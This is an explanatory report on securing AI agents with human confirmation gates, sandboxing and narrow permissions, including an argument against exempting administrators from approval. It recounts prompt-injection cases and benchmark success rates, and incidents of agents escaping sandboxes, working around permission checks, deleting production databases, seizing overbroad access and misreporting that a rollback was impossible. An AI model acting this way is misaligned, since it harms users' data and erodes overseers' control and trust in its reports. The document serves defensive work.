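# Human approval and sandboxed execution for AI agents: confirmation gates, gVisor, Firecracker and blast-radius limits

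## How a manipulated model comes to act on a computer

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It runs programs, changes files, queries databases and sends messages itself, often over many steps, whereas a chatbot leaves the reader to act on its answers. This makes agents useful, but it also means that a mistake or a deception can result in a deleted database or a leaked password rather than just bad text.

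Developers try to prevent this by training models to behave well. Two other defences do not rely on the model's behaviour. A confirmation gate holds a proposed action until a person approves it. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running in it can read, change and contact. Both act between the text a model reads and the machine that carries out its requests, so this report describes that path first.

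### The agent loop

Suppose a software company puts an agent on its support desk to handle customers' bug reports. The agent reads each report, writes and runs code to reproduce the fault, looks up the customer's account in a database, and can email the customer or anyone else.

The model at the centre of this agent produces only text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. The two work in a loop:

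1. The harness assembles the model's input. This holds the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the bug report, and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
2. The model reads the input and writes its next output. If it needs to act, the output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it: this script to run, or this address and message for an email.
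3. The harness picks out the tool call and decides whether to run it. The simplest harness runs every well-formed call. A confirmation gate belongs at this point.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input as more text, whether that is the script's output, some rows from the database or an error message. Then the loop starts again, until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

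*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this cycle under its common name, ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought about what to do, takes an action, observes the result, and bases its next thought on that observation. Such an agent adapts well. If the first script fails to reproduce the bug, the model can use the error message to write a better one.

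When the harness starts a script, the operating system runs it as a process. The process can calculate within its own memory, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to the disk, the network and other processes. To open a file, start another program or connect to another computer, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel grants or refuses the request based on the permissions of the user account that the process runs under. A system call does not record why the program made it, or whether a person or a model wrote the program. If the support agent's scripts run under an engineer's account, they can open every file that the engineer can.

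Sandboxes for code sit between the process and the rest of the machine. However, the harness often passes emails and database queries to a separate service, using credentials that the company has issued. Limiting what scripts can do will not stop a message that the harness itself sends.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Suppose a bug report describes a fault but also contains instructions that somebody planted to steer the agent. The harness cannot easily distinguish these instructions from the rest of the report, and it puts the whole text into the model's input.

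A language model receives a company's instructions and a stranger's report as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them priority. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed, so a carefully chosen entry could change the command. Programmers now use prepared statements, which fix the command first and pass the user's entry separately, as data that the database will never execute. Processors can also mark regions of memory as holding only data. Current language models have no equally firm division between instructions and data, and a support agent probably has to read the customer's text for meaning,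 because the text describes what the agent needs to reproduce.

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The planted bug report is an indirect injection, because the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads while working. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report that the AI company published with the model in September, points out that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. An email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of them. Anthropic counts an agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf, as the support agent can.

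The loop gives planted text repeated chances to take effect, because each tool result shapes what the model does next. A single tainted result can redirect all the steps that follow. To prevent this, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a design called plan-then-execute, in which the model writes its whole plan before it reads any outside material and a separate component carries out the steps. Text that turns up later cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt the data passed between steps. In their example, an agent that plans to summarise a company report from the web and email the summary to the chief executive will deliver whatever an attacker has put on the web page. The design also suits some jobs better than others. A support agent can hardly plan how to reproduce a bug before it has read the bug report, and if it revises its plan afterwards, text planted in the report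 can influence the new plan.

In a direct injection, the attacker's instructions arrive as the user's own request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, describes a controlled exercise that February in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with instructions the researcher had written. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The defences built into and around the model look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user appeared to have asked for the transfer. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials behind a file boundary the agent could not cross.

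### Three sources of harm

Injection is only one way for an agent to do damage. The same article sorts the risks by where they start.

User misuse includes deliberate harm and carelessness, such as telling an agent to bypass a check the user finds annoying or to run a destructive command the user does not understand.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. Its July 2026 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Better models misread situations less often, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around broken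 permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching further agents with permission checks switched off. In these and similar cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model was trying to complete the user's task.

Outside attack covers prompt injection together with conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

The categories overlap in practice, as in the February exercise, which involved an outside attacker, an unwitting user and a model that did as it was told. This matters less for the two defences, because neither has to establish the cause. A command that deletes the customer table is the same whether it was prompted by a malicious bug report, a hurried employee or the model's own bad idea about how to reproduce a fault. The gate stops the command at the harness, and the sandbox limits what it can reach. Anthropic gives the example that if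 credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside it can leak them, whatever the cause.

This independence has limits. A gate relies on a person's judgement instead of the model's, and in the February exercise the attacker had already fooled the person at the keyboard. A sandbox is software and can have faults. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model use a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment, an incident the company rated low in severity.

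### Chance and damage

Anthropic's article divides the risk of an agent into two parts, the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. In the simplest model, the expected loss is the product of the two. Better training and filtering reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage, or blast radius, grows as companies give agents more access. A year before the article appeared, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine. If failures become ten times rarer while the damage each could do grows a hundredfold, the expected loss rises tenfold.

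A gate works mainly on the likelihood, by stopping some bad proposals before they become actions. A sandbox works mainly on the damage.

Prompt injections are much less likely to succeed than they were. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from about the same time, based on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and 100 attempts succeeded in 63%. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. In September, Fable 5.1 also stood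 at 0.1% for a single attempt, and at 1.0% after 15, on a different Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. The best result from another developer's model on that benchmark was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's successor came out on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These numbers come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend, and results depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A good score can also worsen when new attacks are added. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based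 prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, though other details of the testing may also have changed.

In the hardest published test, Gray Swan trains an attacking program on the same scenarios it is later scored on. The program gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's September results, for models that reason before they answer, show how much the share of attempts that succeed can differ from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The probes in the table are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

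| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios that fell at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, coding, earlier attacker | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

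When a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology intercepts a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, in this test Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback explains the 56.87%, because every successful attack by the stronger program came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is a good result for Fable 5.1, but a company that deploys it gets both models, so an attacker faces both.

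Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which is fair because real attackers do not usually know the details of their target's set-up, and each failed attempt risks exposing them. A support desk is still a fairly easy target, because it invites text from strangers, who can send another report if the first one fails.

A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts give about 9.5%. Real attempts are not independent, and the measured totals are usually lower. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 4.7% per attempt gives 99% after 100 attempts under this formula, but Gray Swan measured 63%. This is probably because attacks almost never work in some scenarios and work easily in others. Sonnet 5's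 0.3% in the table amounts to about 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, all in just seven of the 40 scenarios. An average rate can therefore hide a few weak spots, and an attacker who finds one can come back to it.

Even a low average rate lets some attacks succeed when many agents are in use. At a rate of 0.1%, planted reports sent to a thousand support desks will on average get one agent to follow them. The harm to that agent's company depends on what the agent can do, and the other 999 refusals don't reduce it. The harm is small if the agent can only read the records for the bug in hand, but much greater if it can delete the customer database and write to every customer.

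## Which actions count as destructive or external

The support agent may make hundreds of tool calls a day, and most of them only run a test or look something up. If a confirmation gate held every call, the reviewer would soon stop reading the requests. The harness has to pick out the few calls worth holding, and the usual candidates are destructive and external actions.

An action is destructive if it deletes or overwrites something that would be hard or impossible to restore completely. For example, deleting a customer table is destructive if the company would have to rebuild it from a year of invoices, or if the only backup is a month old and lacks recent changes.

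An action is external if it changes something outside the user's own environment or discloses something private there. Examples are sending an email, publishing a file, paying a bill and uploading data. This test is more useful than counting every action with an outside effect, which would include every visit to a web page because the server records the visit.

Many actions are unusual, costly or privileged without being destructive or external. Installing an obscure compiler in a sandbox is unusual, but anyone can remove it. A test that occupies a hundred processors overnight is costly, but a spending limit controls it better than an approval request. Opening a protected log file may require administrator rights, but it changes nothing. Conversely, emailing the customer list to a stranger is an external action that a junior employee can take without special rights. Permission systems mostly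 track privilege, so they are a poor guide to which actions need approval.

Somebody also has to decide where the user's environment ends. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer (a separate model) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, this reviewer at first treats only the working folder and the online code repositories already linked to it as trusted. Even a company's own cloud storage counts as external until someone adds it to a list. The boundary can also fall inside a company. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March 2026, mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, which took the token outside the engineer's own environment even though it stayed inside Anthropic.

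### When a deletion is permanent

Two deletions at the hosting company Railway in April 2026 show how hard it is to judge from the command alone how destructive an action is. In the first, described in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer deleted the wrong one of two storage volumes and asked for the data back. A Railway employee replied that customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the web dashboard. This customer had used the API, the interface meant for other software, where deletions were immediate and permanent.

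Eleven days later, an AI agent deleted the volume that held PocketOS's live database by the same route. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, and its founder described the loss in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. Railway's API required no confirmation for the deletion. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked, but nothing enforced them. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains but that also authorised deletions.

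PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and were lost with it, leaving only a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data three days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery probably drew on the offsite copies Railway keeps in case of fires and hardware failures. Crane had complained that customers could not restrict what a token was allowed to do. Railway replied, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, although it was not obvious which kind to pick when creating one. Railway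 also announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that API deletions would now wait 48 hours, like those made from the dashboard, and Abdelwahab added that backup deletions would be delayed too.

The deletion counts as destructive even though the data was later recovered, because a gate has to classify an action before it runs. At that point, PocketOS had no reliable way to recover the data. It did not control the offsite copies, and more than a day after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

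The agent's own judgment of whether an action is reversible is also unreliable. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service writes software from plain-language requests, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database. The available accounts are second-hand. Explain Analyze's *If Your Guardrail Is a Prompt, You Don't Have a Guardrail* puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records. According to Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI*, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, to change nothing. These instructions were only text in the model's input, with no separate approval step to enforce them. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. At PocketOS the agent instead underestimated the damage. It told Crane it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Models' explanations of their own actions are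 weak evidence, but a wrong guess would fit the facts.

Whether a deletion is reversible depends largely on how the storage is configured. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a feature that keeps deleted files for seven days by default, which customers can extend to 90 days or switch off. Amazon's cloud service offers a similar retention period for deleted disk volumes (AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025)). The same delete request can therefore be recoverable in one account and permanent in another. Someone also has to notice the loss before the retention period ends, and a 48-hour period that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone is back at work on Monday.

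Deleting a database is harder to classify when its backups sit under the same account. Backups on a separate volume would have survived the mistake at PocketOS, but an agent with credentials for the whole account can delete the database with one call and the backups with another, and a manipulated agent might well do both. A gate should treat deleting a database as destructive unless a recent copy exists somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access.

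### Actions that make later harm possible

Turning off Google's soft delete is neither destructive nor external in itself, but it makes later deletions permanent. It belongs in a third class of actions, along with granting permissions and weakening security settings. Anthropic's reviewer has a group of rules for this class called "degrade security posture", which covers disabling logs, installing new login keys and changing the agent's own permission settings.

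Permission changes need approval at the time they are made, even though they are easy to undo. Suppose the support agent gives itself the right to delete customer records on Monday, and an administrator withdraws that right on Tuesday. The withdrawal does not restore any records the agent deleted in between. The company also cannot rely on a gate at the moment of deletion, because the agent may have used its new rights to remove that gate.

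Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company, one from each class.

In the external action, Claude tried to put a report on an internal drive and, when that failed, turned to a public code-sharing site. This would have made the same report, shared for the same purpose, available to everyone instead of only Anthropic's staff.

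In the destructive case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of containers that a computing cluster manages together. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training AI models. Killing a process discards what it holds in memory but does not delete files, so the damage depends on how recently each training job had saved its progress. With this many jobs running, some work would almost certainly have been lost.

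The last case was a request for read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. This would not have caused any immediate loss, but a single bad command could later have affected everything in the account.

Anthropic chose these examples to show its reviewer working, so they are weak evidence of how often it works. They are more useful for showing what capable agents do when they meet an obstacle in a task. As far as Anthropic reports, none of the three involved an attacker.

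The same article grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. Anthropic had a model apply this scale to sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model also used a second scale to score how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

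Keeping the two scores apart is sensible because a request makes it more likely that the user wanted a deletion but doesn't make the deletion less severe. The harm scale is less suited to deciding what a gate should hold, because it combines how far the damage spreads with how permanent it is, and those can differ. Deleting production rows is the example for a 7, but rows that were backed up an hour ago are a much smaller loss than rows that exist nowhere else.

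### Hard cases

Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a version control program that stores a permanent copy of the work each time they commit it. Changes since the last commit exist only in the working files. A command that resets those files is harmless if everything is committed, but otherwise it destroys the only copy of the uncommitted changes. Anthropic's reviewer now receives the repository's current status before it evaluates such a command, so it can check for uncommitted changes.

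Ordinary edits can also be destructive, though less visibly. In March, Anthropic let Claude Code change files inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that users can inspect the changes through version control. This works for committed files, but if the agent overwrites a file that the user has never committed, version control cannot restore it. One copy of Anthropic's default rules, in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, lists the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session among the actions to block. This is a reasonable dividing line, since files the agent made during the session are usually easy to recreate.

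Pushing code means uploading commits to a shared repository. A push to a private repository that belongs to the user's team stays within the environment, even though the data travels to another company's servers. A push to a public repository publishes the code, and deleting it afterwards does not remove copies that strangers have made. Anthropic said in August that its reviewer checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository. The documentation describes a more limited check, in which the reviewer assumes a repository is private unless the name and host suggest otherwise or something in the conversation shows that it is public. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so if the agent looks up the repository's status, the answer does not reach the reviewer. A public project with an ordinary name could therefore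 be treated as private, which is more dangerous than treating a private project as public.

Anthropic's rules prohibit putting passwords and personal data even in a private repository. A push can also trigger other events. If the branch is called "production", the new code may go straight to customers, so the reviewer judges the push as a possible release.

Sending an email is an external action because nobody can reliably recall the message, while saving a draft in the user's own mailbox is neither external nor destructive. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, uses this distinction. In its example, a planted message causes an assistant that summarises email to forward private information to an attacker. One remedy is to let the assistant write drafts and have the user press "send". A scheduled message should count as sent when the agent schedules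 it, since it will go out without further action.

An agent can leak data just by reading a web page, because it has to send the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data such as a customer's name or a password. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's reviewer by default allowed read-only web requests, meaning those that change nothing on the server. Anthropic was aware that such requests can leak data, because the simulated leaks it used to test the reviewer included credentials placed in web addresses.

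### What the published lists have in common

OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean that an application can do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output, whatever the cause. It traces the problem to tools with too many functions, credentials with too many permissions, and actions that run without anyone checking them. OWASP moved the risk from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking used incident data for the first time. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, a practitioner vote counted for three quarters of the result and 6,639 recorded incidents for the rest. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert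 opinion and incident data match most clearly.

OWASP asks for human approval of "high-impact" actions, but its excessive-agency guidance gives examples without defining the term. A separate cheat sheet (Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* is a copy of it) sorts actions into four levels of risk, with searches at the bottom and money transfers and database deletions at the top. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists for their automated reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes OpenAI's list.

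| Effect | OWASP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data disappears | Deleting documents or database records | Deleting data | Mass deletion in cloud storage, overwriting shared code history |
| Something leaves | Sending email, posting to social media, transferring money | Moving data out, exposing secrets | Sending internal data outside, or to a service the user never named |
| Protection weakens | "Security-sensitive" actions | Weakening security settings | Disabling logs, adding login keys, changing the agent's own permissions |
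| Untrusted code runs | Running any code | Running untrusted code | Running code from outside repositories |
| Shared systems change | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Releasing to production, changing jobs the agent did not create |

All three lists include deletion, disclosure and security changes. They differ more in who decides whether an action goes ahead. OWASP wants a person to decide, while Anthropic and OpenAI give their lists to a model that decides what to block. OpenAI's reviewer considers only actions that would go beyond the sandbox. Both companies usually allow an action if the user has clearly requested it. Under Anthropic's rules, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the shared history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite that history does.

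Anthropic makes an exception for sending data to outsiders, which its reviewer is meant never to approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The February exercise with the tricked employee is a good argument for this exception, because the harmful request appeared to come from the user.

### Effects and command names

The simplest way to build any of these lists into a harness is to identify tools by name. The sample code in the OWASP cheat sheet does this with a table that assigns each tool a risk level. Writing a file is medium risk, running code is high, and any tool missing from the table defaults to high.

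But one command can have very different effects, depending on what it acts on and where its output goes. Under the sample table, a file write that destroys the only copy of a document gets a medium rating, while a script that adds two numbers gets a high one. Different commands can also have the same effect. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with certain words will miss the same push written another way. A general tool for running code is even harder to classify, because a script can do nearly anything the more specific tools can.

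Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge an action by its real-world impact. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. This is harder than matching names, which at least gives the same result every time. The reviewer has to know the state of the files and the nature of the destination, but it sometimes lacks that information and can misjudge what it has.

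Tool names are a much more reliable guide to what tools can do when the tools are narrow. OWASP recommends replacing open-ended tools with specific ones, so an agent that needs to save a file gets a tool for saving files instead of a general command line. If the support agent's only email tool saves drafts, the tool's name accurately describes what it can do.

The service that holds the data can catch deletions even more reliably, because every deletion has to pass through it however the agent phrases the command. OWASP advises developers to enforce permissions there rather than leave the decision to the model. Railway's fix works at this level. Its API now delays every volume deletion for 48 hours, so it does not need to recognise a dangerous script or know whether the caller is a person or an agent.

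## Why the requester's role does not replace approval

Exempting senior staff from approval is sensible when they make requests themselves but a poor rule for agents, because an administrator's agent can act on instructions the administrator never gave. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every caller, but many companies would rather make exceptions, most obviously for seniority. A gate with that exception would hold an intern's request to delete a database and let an administrator's through, because the company already trusts administrators with deletions.

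### Role-based access control

Most large organisations use role-based access control to decide who may do what. They attach permissions to roles, such as "support engineer" or "database administrator", and assign people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, the company changes their role instead of dozens of separate permissions. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. By 2010 it covered most users in companies of 500 or more people.

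*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes two refinements that matter for agents. Roles can form a hierarchy, in which a senior role has every permission of the roles below it. A company can also separate duties by barring anyone from holding two conflicting roles, such as spending requester and spending approver.

A person's role establishes what kinds of action they may take, but not whether they want a particular action now. A command is good evidence that they want it if they typed the command themselves, but much weaker evidence if an agent wrote it.

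### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a version of this problem that occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging notes to any file the user named. Tymshare had also let it write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, and that folder held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

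The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own folder permission, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The Tymshare user would have had no capability for the billing file and so could not have passed one on.

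In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted operations.

An agent can become a confused deputy in two ways. It may have wide permissions of its own, so that an intern can use it to do things they could not do directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists this case among the threats to agents that manage computing clusters. Or the agent may have exactly the permissions of the administrator it works for, but follow a stranger's instructions in text it has read.

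Capabilities give less protection against a stranger whose text the agent reads while working for an administrator. The agent needs the administrator's capabilities to do the work, and it still holds them when it reads the stranger's text. To guard against misuse, the harness would also have to track which text each proposed action came from.

### Two other meanings of "role"

In writing about agents, "role" can also mean the label on a message or the function of an agent, and neither meaning relates to a person's seniority.

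Message labels mark where each part of a model's input came from. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, from highest to lowest: system messages from the model's provider, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages containing the results of tool calls. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

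Guo and colleagues define this rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ share any responses, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. Otherwise, the model ignores the instructions at that rank and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁. The rule doesn't take the user's job into account, because an intern's message and an administrator's both carry the label "user".

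An agent's role can also be its assigned function. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a "DataReader" agent, which can never write data or send messages, even if its plan includes such a step. Here, role-based access control applies to the agent itself, whoever is using it. In the rest of this section, "role" means a person's position.

### The argument

The case against a seniority exception rests on four premises:

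1. An agent acts with its user's authority.
2. Text from outsiders can direct the agent.
3. A role is evidence about a person, and not about where an instruction came from.
4. A role with more permissions lets a misdirected agent do more damage.

When an agent proposes to delete a database, it may have misunderstood what its user wants. Knowing that the user is an administrator doesn't resolve that uncertainty, and a mistake made with an administrator's permissions can do more damage. Whether approval is required should therefore depend on the action, and an administrator's agent should go through the same confirmation gate as an intern's.

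The premise about authority is often true but depends on the set-up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, describes the common practice of running an agent on the user's machine under the user's account, which lets the agent impersonate the user. The benchmark results given earlier support the premise about outsiders' text, although attacks now rarely succeed against the best models.

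Almost by definition, a requester's role is evidence of who logged in and opened the session, not of who wrote each sentence the model has read since.

If a senior role includes every permission of a junior one, the worst action it allows is at least as harmful as the worst action the junior role allows. Seniority here refers to permissions, which may not match rank in the company. For example, a chief executive may have no access to a database that a technician can delete.

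Some published designs already base approval requirements on the action. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, bases them on the type of operation and the resource affected, along with signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. Reads need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter review. Podala Narasimha proposes a scheme based on the action and the environment, but reports no measured results. An agent may restart a service freely in development but needs approval in production. It needs approval to delete anything in development and cannot delete anything in production. The requester's seniority does not change the requirements in either scheme.

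### An intern and an administrator

Suppose an intern and an administrator use agents built on the same model. The figures here are invented. Each agent does 1,000 tasks a year, and in one task in 10,000, planted text leads it to propose the most harmful action its permissions allow. The intern's agent can at worst wipe a test database that costs $2,000 to rebuild. The administrator's agent can delete the customer database and its backups, which would cost $2 million. The approval gate stops nine in ten of these proposals, and each approval request takes $1 worth of the user's time.

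| | Intern | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss if one succeeds | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without a gate | $200 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with a gate | $20 | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost of answering requests | $50 (50 requests) | $500 (500 requests) |

A company can expect to lose $200,020 a year to manipulation if it gates only the intern's agent, and $20,200 if it gates only the administrator's agent. A company that can gate only one of them should therefore choose the administrator's agent, which is the opposite of the seniority exception.

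The two agents might not be equally easy to manipulate. Administrators may be more careful about what they give their agents to read, though attackers also have more reason to target administrators. But without a gate, the administrator's agent would have to be manipulated a thousand times less often than the intern's for their expected losses to be equal.

A better argument for an exception is that an administrator who answers 500 requests a year may read each one less carefully than an intern who answers 50. With these figures, though, the administrator's gate pays for itself even if it stops only 1% of bad proposals, because it then saves $2,000 a year and costs $500.

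### Objections

An administrator could run the command by hand, and a confirmation gate does not take that ability away. Typing the command would show that the administrator intended to run it. When an agent issues the command instead, approval at the gate provides that evidence.

The objection is stronger when the administrator has explicitly told the agent to delete a particular database. Asking for confirmation then gives little protection against planted text, and the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI usually let such requests through. Confirmation can still catch an agent that has picked the wrong database. If a harness skips it, the justification is that the action exactly matches the request, which would apply equally to an intern who had permission to delete that database.

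**Message labels rank instructions, but models do not follow the ranking perfectly.** Text planted in a bug report arrives with the lowest-ranked label, so a model that always followed the ranking would never let it override the user. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6% of cases, and the user's over a tool result's in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

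Many of these tests checked whether planted text could change the language or the facts in an answer, so the rates don't measure how often dangerous attacks succeed. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions. Training also helps. Guo and colleagues raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human attackers who adapted to the model from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model still failed against those attackers about one time in eight.

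Even in principle, the ranking resolves only conflicts between instructions. A planted request to copy someone else into an email does not contradict the user's request to send the email. A model that applied the shrinking-set rule literally would do both. McCauley and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a tool result can supply information but has no authority to add instructions. This standard suits agents better, but a model still has to learn it. Labels also don't help when the attacker's text arrives under the user's label.

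Narrower permissions are often enough, and a company should narrow them before it adds an approval gate. If the support agent has no permission to delete customer records, nobody needs to approve such deletions. Del Rosario and colleagues go further and give an agent only the tool it needs for the current step, so it cannot send email while calculating a total.

Some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that clears out old databases has to be able to delete databases, and no permission can limit it to the ones its user wants deleted. Ordinary role permissions are also fairly coarse. Podala Narasimha points out that in Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing containers, a role can allow an agent to change the number of running copies of a service but cannot stop it from setting that number to zero, which would shut the service down. A separate rule has to check the values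 in the request.

It is also hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. In the NIST discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the industry how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent with too few permissions cannot finish its work, so companies face steady pressure to grant more than it may need.

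An agent that runs overnight may need to act while its user is asleep and unable to approve the action. The agent cannot tell from the user's role whether they would approve it.

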